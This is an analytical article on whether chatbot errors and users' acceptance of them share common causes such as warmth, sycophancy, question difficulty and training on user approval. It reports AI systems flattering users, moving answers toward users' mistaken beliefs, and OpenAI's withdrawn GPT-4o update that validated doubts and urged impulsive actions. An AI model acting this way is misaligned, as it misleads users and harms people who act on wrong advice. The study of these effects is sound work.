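# Model errors and user overtrust: testing whether they are independent or share a cause

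## The two failures, and what independence between them means

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give some wrong answers on almost every kind of question. Many of these answers do no harm because the user notices the mistake or never acts on it. Harm usually requires both that the model makes an error and that the user goes along with it. If these two failures are independent, we can estimate how often they occur together by measuring the rate of each and multiplying. If some factor makes both more likely at once, this estimate will be too low.

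Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading that table salt was bad for him. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with an upper reference limit of 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital. The substitution was wrong as dietary advice, and he followed it. He had studied nutrition at college, so ignorance of the subject does not obviously explain why he did. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none of them repeated the mistake, though he criticised their answers for what they left out.

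### Terms

A *model error* is an answer that is wrong by a standard the evaluator set before the user saw the answer. The timing matters in cases like Illingworth's retest. An answer that omits a warning is an error only if the standard required the warning, and an evaluator who decides whether it did after learning what the user did will be tempted to fit the standard to the outcome.

*Acceptance* means that the user adopts the answer or acts on it, whatever they say about trusting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behaviour. Sceptical users may still accept many answers because doing so saves time or effort. *Overtrust* is more reliance on a model than its accuracy warrants. The most direct measure of it is the *miss rate*, the share of wrong answers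 that users accept.

*Joint failure* occurs when the model is wrong and the user accepts the answer. Its probability follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(joint failure) = P(model error) × P(acceptance, given model error)

If a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and users accept 40 of those 100, the joint failure rate is exactly 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%, whether or not the two failures are independent. Multiplying rates from different sources, such as an error rate from a benchmark without users and a miss rate from an experiment on other questions, is called the *product rule* and requires an assumption about independence.

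A *common cause* is one factor that changes the chance of both failures. Question difficulty is one candidate. Others are traits, which are lasting features of how a model answers. Three traits matter most here. *Warmth* is language that leads users to infer friendliness and good intent. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *Fluency* is smooth, well-organised, confident wording, whatever the content.

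*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to be warmer and its error rate rises by about that much, from 10% to 17%. Suppose also that the warmth raises the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that users accept, from 40% to 60% (both miss rates are invented). Joint failure, in which the chatbot is wrong and the user accepts the answer, then rises from 4% to 10.2% of answers. A tester who looks only at accuracy would see errors multiply by 1.7, while joint failures multiply by about 2.5. A tester who combines the new error rate with the old miss rate would get a joint failure rate of 6.8%, which is a third too low.

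### Three claims under one name

People who call the two failures independent may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One is *unselective acceptance*, in which the user accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. Acceptance is then statistically independent of correctness, and the joint failure rate equals the error rate times the overall acceptance rate. This independence is not reassuring, because it means the user is no better at screening out errors than someone accepting answers at random. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the user accepts 90% of its answers, 9% of answers end in joint failure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference, and unselective acceptance is the complete lack of that ability. The lack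 may not show up in results, because a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will perform well.

Users can do worse than this. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives three signs that reliance has become excessive:

- users accept suggestions at a rate above the system's accuracy;
- they accept incorrect suggestions more often than correct ones;
- they give up their own right answers for the system's wrong ones more readily than they give up their own wrong answers for its right ones.

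Unselective acceptance is the boundary of the middle test. Beyond it, wrong answers are the more convincing ones.

A similar-looking condition in the reliability literature means something close to the opposite. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled experts who read breast X-rays with the help of a program that marks suspicious features. They point out that if a reader misses cancers equally often whether the program has failed or succeeded, the reader's failures are on average independent of the program's. A user who accepts every answer is wrong exactly when the model is wrong, so his final errors depend completely on the model's, even though his acceptance does not depend on whether the model is correct. Finding that errors are uncorrelated is therefore different from finding that acceptance is uncorrelated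 with correctness, and anyone using these studies has to check which one the researchers tested.

Another claim, *unlinked rates*, is that the miss rate is not higher on the questions or in the settings where the error rate is higher. The product rule depends on this claim. There is some reason to doubt it, since *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites several earlier studies that associate stronger over-reliance with more challenging tasks, and models presumably err more on those tasks.

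The remaining claim, *different blind spots*, is that a person and a model working separately fail on different items. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes this independence as a common assumption in research on human–AI teams. The paper finds it plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are sparse and look like noise, but warns that the formulas change if the person and the model share systematic weaknesses, for example on particular subpopulations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software assurance, argues more generally that human reviewers and generative models have different blind spots because they come out of different training processes, with different data and objectives. Image perturbations that reliably fool classifiers influence people only under severe time limits, and then much less. The paper concedes that human teams working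 separately still make correlated mistakes, which one standard model attributes to inputs that are hard for everyone. But it argues that the relevant overlap is between the reviewer's mistakes and the machine's, which could be small even if different reviewers make many of the same mistakes.

That may well be right, but it is little evidence about whether people accept the model's errors. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) sets out the eight possible combinations of a person's own judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision. In a yes-or-no task, two of them are joint failures: either the person was already wrong and the advice confirmed it, or the person was right, saw wrong advice and switched. Different blind spots make the first case rare but don't prevent the second. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 of 100 items and the person, working alone, is wrong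 on a different 20. If she then sees the model's answers and accepts half of the 20 wrong ones, joint failure is 10%, even though their solo errors never overlap and the product of their solo error rates is 4%.

### What multiplying averages leaves out

The gap between the product rule and the true rate of joint failure can be calculated exactly. For any question, let p be the chance that the model errs and q the chance that a user accepts the answer if it is wrong. The chance of joint failure on that question is p × q. The overall rate is the average of p × q across all questions, weighted by how often people ask each one.

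Write each p as the average error rate plus a deviation a, and each q as the average miss rate plus a deviation b. Multiplying out gives four terms: the product of the two averages, the average error rate times b, the average miss rate times a, and a × b. Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish over the whole set of questions. The average of a × b is by definition the covariance of p and q. Hence:

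mean of (p × q) = mean p × mean q + covariance(p, q)

If the two rates are unlinked, the last term is zero. If the model errs most where users are least likely to catch errors, the term is positive and the product rule underestimates how often both failures happen together.

Take a set of questions that is half easy and half hard.

| Questions | Share | Error rate p | Miss rate q | Joint failure p × q |
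|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 50% | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Average | | 21% | 45% | 16.1% |

The product rule gives 21% × 45% = 9.45%, but the true rate is 16.1%, about 1.7 times as high. The difference is the covariance between the error rate and the miss rate. Easy questions are 19 points below the average error rate and 35 points below the average miss rate, and hard questions are the same distances above, so the covariance is 0.19 × 0.35 = 0.0665, or 6.65 percentage points.

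The missing 6.65 points come from measuring the miss rate on the wrong sample of errors. An experimenter who plants one error in every question, easy and hard alike, will measure a miss rate of 45%. But about 95% of the model's natural errors, the ones it makes by itself, fall on the hard half. Users accept 76.7% of all natural errors, and 21% × 76.7% gives 16.1% again, so the exact formula holds when the miss rate is measured on natural errors.

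The size of the underestimate also depends on the mix of questions. With 90% easy questions and 10% hard ones, the same rates give 1.0% by the product rule, while the true figure is 3.4%. Both figures are smaller than before, but the product rule now underestimates by a factor of 3.4 instead of 1.7, so a mostly easy workload can look safer than it is.

The covariance need not be positive. If the two miss rates in the table were swapped, so that users were careless with easy questions and wary of hard ones, joint failure would be 2.8%, and the product rule would overstate it more than threefold. Its sign therefore has to be measured. The identity also holds if p and q vary across model versions, tones of voice or groups of users instead of questions, which is how a trait such as warmth enters the calculation.

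Strigini and colleagues applied the identity to a reader and a program that look for the same features separately. They took it from research on fault-tolerant software, in which engineers run several separately written versions of a program in the hope that they will not all fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews that research and concludes that the assumption of independent failures between versions does not hold, so an assessor must estimate the actual dependence, which is hard. If versions that cannot influence each other still fail together, independence is a poor default assumption for a user who reads the model's answer before making up her mind.

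The X-ray paper gives its own example of easy and difficult cases, using made-up numbers that its authors consider realistic in order of magnitude. The program fails on 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. Where it has failed, readers miss 18% of the easy cancers and 90% of the difficult ones. In a trial with 80% easy cases, program and reader would therefore both fail on 8.4% of cancers, whereas multiplying their average failure rates would give 4.5%. The example also shows where improving the program would help most. In the paper's imagined clinic, where 90% of cases are easy, a tenfold cut in the program's failures on easy cases lowers the readers' total failure rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, even though they make up only a tenth of the total.

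### The case for multiplying anyway

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, defends something close to independence, and he has a practical reason. He is answering the makers of LabSafety Bench, a test of how well models recognise laboratory hazards, who judged current models unsafe to deploy because they fell short of 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. A laboratory already has a human in it, and that human gets tired, overlooks things in plain sight while concentrating on something else, and after months of routine stops noticing small departures from procedure. A hazard gets through only if both the human and the AI miss it. He multiplies the two miss rates:

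| Scenario | Human misses | AI misses | Both miss, by Radpour's product | Both miss, if the misses overlap as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Ordinary human, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Tired human on a night shift | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

The last column, which is not his, follows from the same miss rates if the less reliable party also misses every hazard that the more reliable one misses.

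He justifies the product by arguing that the two failures have different causes. A language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency, so an AI that checks alongside the human as an audit layer should fail for reasons unrelated to human lapses. Its typical mistake is a needless warning, which wastes some time, whereas a missed hazard may end in an explosion. He also cites evidence from medicine, where AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. On this view, rejecting an assistant because it is only 65% accurate on a benchmark may leave people less safe than using it would.

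Much of this argument is persuasive. An assistant that catches two hazards in three is useful to someone who misses one in five, so long as it catches some of the ones that person misses. Radpour's 6% is less convincing because it assumes that the person's errors and the model's are independent. Their different reasons for failing make a low correlation likely, but not a correlation of zero, because tiredness accounts for only part of what people miss. A hazard that few people have ever written about could escape both a well-rested researcher and a model trained on what people have written. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people working alone and those of a model, where zero means independence. If that held for laboratory hazards, the 6% would become about 13.5%. The medical figures do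 not establish independence either, since more than half of the original error rate remained after the AI was added.

Radpour's joint failure is also a different event from a user accepting a wrong answer. In his model, a human searches for hazards with a fixed 80% success rate, and the AI adds to what she finds. He acknowledges that the gain depends on whether people act on the AI's prompts, and that "the most dangerous regime arises when errors become correlated", as happens when people defer uncritically to wrong output. So his disagreement with someone who worries about overtrust is narrower than his table suggests. They differ on whether people will keep using the AI as an auditor once they have it.

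Strigini and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. The X-ray program's designers meant readers to examine the films alone before looking at the program's marks. Looking at both together is faster, and the clinical trials and ordinary practice may not have stopped readers from doing so, perhaps without noticing. A reader who does this may treat an unmarked area as safe. Her miss rate is then no longer the one researchers measured when she worked alone, so the measured rate can't be used in Radpour's multiplication. The problem is worse with a chatbot, because most people open it to get the answer.

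### Why the answer matters for severe risks

Wrongly assuming independence can put an estimate of the rate of bad dietary advice off by a factor of two. For very severe harms, it can put the estimate off by many orders of magnitude, because arguments for safety there tend to rest on several safeguards at once. Engineers call this defence in depth, and Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to it when describing their approach to safety. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, the probability that all fail together is 0.0000000001. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, the same as for a single safeguard.

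Real systems lie somewhere between these cases, but even slight dependence can make total failure far more likely than the calculation for independent safeguards suggests. Suppose that some condition disables all ten safeguards together one time in a hundred. The chance of total failure is then at least 0.01, a hundred million times the figure for independence, however well each safeguard works the rest of the time. Such calculations often count a person who reads and approves a model's output as one of the safeguards. If the output that most needs stopping is also the output that reads best, that person's failure rate on ordinary material is the wrong one to multiply with the other safeguards' rates.

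## List the causes that could link the two failures

An evaluator who finds that a model errs most where users are least likely to notice needs to know the cause before she can do much about it. Making a chatbot less warm, for example, will not help if the cause is that some questions are hard for both the model and the user.

### Reichenbach's common-cause principle

In *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a rule for explaining correlations. If two events happen together more often than the product of their probabilities, then either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. Hofer-Szabó's *The Common Cause Principle* quotes Reichenbach's example of two lamps in a room that suddenly go out together. A blown fuse is a more plausible explanation than both bulbs burning out at the same moment by chance.

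The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for another of his examples, a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. Their food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 80% after tainted food and 10% otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the true figure is 7.3%. Once we know whether the food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't change the probability that the other is. Reichenbach called this *screening off*. Evaluators can test a suspected common cause by holding it fixed and checking whether the correlation disappears.

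If there are two common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation that the other produces. For example, an evaluator who compares only equally warm answers may still find that the two failures occur together, because some questions are harder than others. A common cause also does not explain every coincidence. In the example of the two actors, the food was fine on about 12% of the nights when both were ill.

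When we apply the principle to chatbots, the first event is that the model answers a question wrongly. The second is that the user would accept a wrong answer to that question, whether or not she gets one. An experimenter can measure the second event on any question by planting an error. The user's decision comes after the model's answer, so it cannot cause an error in that answer, but it can cause a later one if she accepts a false claim and bases her next question on it.

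Reichenbach's rule leaves out another source of correlation, the way the cases were chosen. Suppose the two failures are independent in the earlier example, where users accept 40 of 100 wrong answers. A file of harm reports will contain some or all of those 40 and none of the 60 that users caught, so a miss rate estimated from the file would be 100%. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found that incidents involving overreliance had become more numerous as AI spread. Such records show that people act on wrong answers, but not how often people catch them.

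### Traits of the model

Warmth is one of the remaining causes that could link model error and user acceptance. Training a model to be warm can raise its error rate, and warmth may also make people more likely to accept its answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) offers evidence for the second effect. In its experiment, 199 people received six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was set to answer half the questions wrongly. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, but they did not check other sources any less. Warmth seems to have changed what people concluded from conflicting sources, not whether they looked for any. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment does not test whether warmth makes a model less accurate.

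Sycophancy can also contribute to both model errors and overtrust, and it may be possible to prevent one effect without preventing the other. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes MIT research that separates *numerical* sycophancy, in which the model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from *verbal* sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. Numerical sycophancy makes answers wrong, while verbal sycophancy may make wrong answers easier to accept. However, a model could flatter its users and still give them the right figure.

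If a trait such as warmth causes both failures, two versions of a model that differ in that trait will differ in both error rate and miss rate on the same questions. The logs of a single version may show no link, because a trait that never varies cannot produce a correlation. For example, a chatbot could be equally warm in every answer, and its warmth could raise both rates, while its errors and its users' misses looked unrelated from one question to the next. Multiplying the two rates would then be safe as long as both came from the warm version.

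### Hard questions

Question difficulty can link the two failures even if no trait does. A harder question can make the model more likely to err and the user more likely to accept its answer. Users may accept the answer because people who know little about a subject have little to check it against. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents, reports preliminary evidence that inappropriate reliance is worse when the answer is complex.

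*Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) reports a small experiment that shows what this can look like. Twenty-two people answered four yes-or-no questions about medical treatments before and after searching, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They could use a web search engine, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 (a far weaker model than today's), or both.

| Does the treatment help? | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
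|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antioxidants for female subfertility | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Traction for low back pain | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Melatonin for jet lag | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Sealants against tooth decay | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |

People ended up about as confident on the questions where searching had misled them as on the ones where it had helped, so they could not use their confidence to tell when they were wrong. The chatbot was not the only cause, since most people used both the chatbot and the search engine on the two questions where searching misled them. Something about those questions seems to have led both tools and their users to the wrong answer. The correct answer to both was that the treatment does not help, so the cause may be a shared bias in what people write about treatments rather than general difficulty, but four questions are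 too few to decide.

Difficulty can also protect users from overtrust if they notice it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants were less likely to agree with the chatbot's answer when they judged the question too hard for it. This helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones. Difficulty therefore links the two failures most strongly when a question is harder than it looks. The link should appear across questions given to a single version of a model, and it should shrink when an evaluator compares only questions of similar difficulty.

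### What the user already believes

The man who ate bromide had decided that chloride was bad for him before he asked ChatGPT about it. A wrong belief like this can contribute to both failures. It can lead to model error by shaping the wording of the question, since a sycophantic model tends to repeat what the user seems to think. It can also lead the user to accept the answer, since the answer confirms what they already thought.

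The wording of a query can cause harm even without sycophancy. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) found that people's prior beliefs shape the terms they search for on both Google and ChatGPT. The narrow results then limit how far they change their minds. Prompting users to correct for this themselves had limited success.

*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 search queries from people checking misleading news articles. In 46% of cases the searcher ended up believing the article, and this was more common when the query borrowed words from the headline. The data cannot show whether the belief or the query came first, since people who already believed an article may have been more likely to copy its wording.

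It seems plausible that people check an answer less when it agrees with them, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the citations. Yazan and colleagues cite Elsweiler and colleagues for the claim that users fail to fact-check results that confirm their beliefs. But the relevant sentence, in Elsweiler and colleagues' literature review, cites earlier work showing that users *favour* such results. Their own analysis did not compare how thoroughly people checked confirming and contradicting answers.

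*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its 81 participants read short descriptions of symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses, listened to a scripted AI recommendation and then chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of trials where it agreed. They also decided faster when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

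Someone who hears a second opinion that matches her own has little reason to switch, and a quick decision is only an indirect sign of less checking. The experiment did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so it has no miss rate. It does show that when a model agrees with a mistaken user, it leaves almost no chance that she will correct herself at that point.

In medicine, researchers call this *false confirmation*. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more overall but weakened this effect. The paper also describes a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged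 the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and such cases made up two-thirds of the errors in the study.

This makes the product rule underestimate joint failure, as an invented example shows. The example uses one question and one model, so neither difficulty nor any trait varies. A fifth of users state a wrong belief when they ask. The model errs for 40% of these users, with a miss rate of 90%, and for 5% of the others, with a miss rate of 30%. Overall, the model errs 12% of the time and the miss rate is 42%. Multiplying these gives a joint failure rate of 5.0%, but the true rate is 8.4%. An evaluator who tested the model only with neutrally worded questions would underestimate joint failure even more, because she would measure an error rate of 5%.

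*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a strong version of this worry. Its 1,500 participants made decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them chatted with an AI. The AI was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted with the AI than if they had not. If the AI had entrenched their views, they would have ended up further apart, as 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted. The chat also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer.

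Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. That would explain why instructing the model to be even more sycophantic weakened the effect, though it still did not push people's views apart. The results are averages over all participants, many of whom already leaned toward the right answer. The model may still have confirmed a minority in serious mistakes, but the averages make it unlikely that sycophantic advice usually leaves people more wrong than no advice would.

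### Training on approval

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on human approval, a wrong answer scores as high as a right one unless raters catch the error, which lowers the score. In the diagram, approval training is above the traits, with arrows to warmth, sycophancy and fluency, since raters may like all of these.

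Training on approval also affects which kinds of error survive. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Sixty are obvious, and users accept 10% of those. The other 40 are persuasive, and users accept 80% of them. That makes 38 joint failures, where the model errs and the user accepts the error, for a miss rate of 38%. Training on approval then removes 50 of the obvious errors but only 5 of the persuasive ones. Users now accept 29 of the remaining 45, so the miss rate rises to 64%. The training still helps, because joint failures fall by about a quarter, but errors fall by more than half. A tester who multiplied the new error count by the old miss rate would expect only 17 joint failures. To find out whether this happens in real training, researchers have to compare how well evaluators spot a model's own errors before and after training.

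Users' approval is only a rough guide to accuracy. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users of several chatbots seldom looked at the sources behind an answer. On ChatGPT, where they looked most often, they hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

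An update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer gives user approval more weight. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and later withdrew it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers.

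OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. Two days after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

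The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training. An answer that pleased users without being right would have scored well in both training and testing, so the two had a common cause of failure.

The case is weak evidence about joint failure. OpenAI did not report in either account whether the update made more answers wrong or whether users accepted more of the wrong ones. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether they acted on it. The update also changed several things at once, so its effects can't be attributed to the new reward signal alone. And many users noticed the flattery and complained, which may have made them more suspicious of the model's answers. The case supports the arrow from approval to sycophancy but provides little evidence about the arrows that follow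 it.

User approval does not always push models towards more sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Users may like only a limited amount of agreement.

### Capability and Simpson's paradox

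General capability, by contrast, moves the two failures in opposite directions. More capable models make fewer errors, but they also write more fluently, which makes users more likely to accept their answers. Across a range of models, the error rate should therefore fall as the miss rate rises. Someone who looked only at this pattern might conclude that the two failures offset each other and that traits such as warmth are harmless.

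That conclusion could be an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, although within every age group a larger share died in China.

Here is an invented example with three models, each in a plain and a warm version.

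| Model | Version | Error rate | Miss rate | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Plain | 30% | 30% | 9.0% |
| Small | Warm | 36% | 40% | 14.4% |
| Medium | Plain | 18% | 45% | 8.1% |
| Medium | Warm | 23% | 55% | 12.7% |
| Large | Plain | 6% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Large | Warm | 9% | 70% | 6.3% |

Across the six versions, error rate and miss rate have a correlation of about −0.8. Yet in every model, the warm version is wrong more often and is believed more often when it is wrong, and joint failure is 56% to 75% higher. If people used all six versions equally, the product rule would slightly overstate joint failure, at 10.2% against a true 9.0%, even though warmth makes every model worse on both measures.

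Upgrading to a larger model can hide the effect of a warm tone on joint failure. A company that replaces the plain small model with the warm large one will see joint failure fall from 9.0% to 6.3% and may credit the new tone, but with the plain large model it would have fallen to 3.6%.

The paradox cannot reverse a comparison between warm and plain versions if every model appears equally often in both. Models on the market are not balanced this way. If developers sold only the plain small, plain medium and warm large models, the warm one would have an error rate of 9% and the plain ones would average 24%, so warmth would seem to go with accuracy. Comparing successive releases has another problem, because two quantities that both change steadily over time will be correlated even if nothing connects them. The encyclopedia's entry on the common-cause principle gives the example of sea levels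 in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen for centuries.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, so an evaluator will usually need more than one of the following comparisons.

| Cause | Observation that would reveal it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A trait such as warmth | On the same questions, one version of a model has both a higher error rate and a higher miss rate than another | Remove the trait, or keep the tone and correct the answers; measure both rates again after each change |
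| Question difficulty | Within one version, both rates rise on the same questions, and the link shrinks among questions of similar difficulty | Identify the hard topics and send them to an expert or another independent source |
| The user's wrong belief | On a single question, both rates are higher for users who state the belief, and the model errs less when the evaluator deletes it from the prompt | Train the model not to adopt stated beliefs; show users a broader range of evidence |
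| Training on approval | After the training, users miss a larger share of the model's natural errors, while their miss rate on a fixed set of planted errors stays the same | Reward answers for verified accuracy; test with measures that played no part in training |
| General capability | Across models, the miss rate rises as the error rate falls | Compare versions within each model; measure the miss rate again after every upgrade |
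| Selection of the cases | The link appears in incident reports but not in a random sample of answers | Draw the sample before anyone knows how the answers turned out |

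## Test whether the traits make the model wrong more often

To test whether a trait makes a model wrong more often, an evaluator compares the error rates of two versions of the model on the same questions. The versions should differ only in the trait, which is hard to ensure. Developers often change a model's tone by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of example conversations. Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts, reason worse or write shorter answers, and any of these could raise the error rate regardless of tone. A sound experiment therefore needs a comparison version fine-tuned in the same way but without the trait, an adjustment for answer length, and a separate test of general ability.

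### Warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran this kind of experiment in the study that reported the 7.43-point average cited earlier. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 responses in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts unchanged. The rewrites added empathy, informal wording, validating language and pronouns such as "we". The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer than the originals.

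Each original model and its warm version answered questions from four tests. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test, and the warm versions made more errors on all four.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 points |
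| TriviaQA | General facts | 500 | 4.9 points |

The simple mean of these increases is 6.8 points. The published average of 7.43 points comes from a regression that controls for differences between tests and models. Because many of the original error rates were low, the average relative increase was 60%. In a short summary of the work, Ibrahim and colleagues use the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call the idea a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

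The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.24 points. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user stated a wrong answer as their own belief, both versions erred more often, and the gap was 11 points. When the user expressed both a wrong belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. Testing with only exam questions will therefore understate how often a companion chatbot errs if its users are often upset.

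The abstract gives a much larger increase than any of these, 10 to 30 percentage points, but the paper never derives that range. None of the averages exceeds 12.1 points, so the range probably describes the worst combinations of model, test and context. It also does not seem to fit every model, since the scale in a chart of losses by context runs to 25 points for Qwen-32b but only to about 6 for GPT-4o.

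The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), also changed the unit from percentage points to per cent, reporting 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, 30 per cent more mistakes would raise its error rate to 13%, while an increase of 30 percentage points would raise it to 40%. The measured average increase would raise it to about 17%. Estimates of joint failure should start from that average, or from the figure for the context that best matches the users'.

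### Controls in the Oxford study

Warmth training left the models' general ability mostly unchanged. The warm versions scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original versions also refused harmful requests at similar rates.

Answer length explains little of the gap. Warm answers averaged 734 characters and original answers 877. In these data, each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference accounts for about half a point. After adjustment for length, a gap of 6.99 points remained.

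To check whether fine-tuning itself raised error rates, the researchers had the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and neutral) and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm versions in 79% of the conditions tested. If fine-tuning on these conversations were enough to raise error rates, the cold versions should have shown a similar increase.

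This is good evidence, with some gaps. Llama-8b and Mistral-Small had no cold version. Because cold training was unstable for GPT-4o, its cold version was trained at a lower learning rate than its warm version, so training may have had less chance to reduce its accuracy. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included cold versions of only Qwen-32b and Llama-70b, and the difference between warm and cold was significant in around 90% of conditions. A direct style may also improve accuracy by itself, in which case this difference overstates the harm from warmth.

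The researchers also told the models to be warm without fine-tuning them, using a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The losses were smaller and less consistent, but they still reached 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a wrong belief.

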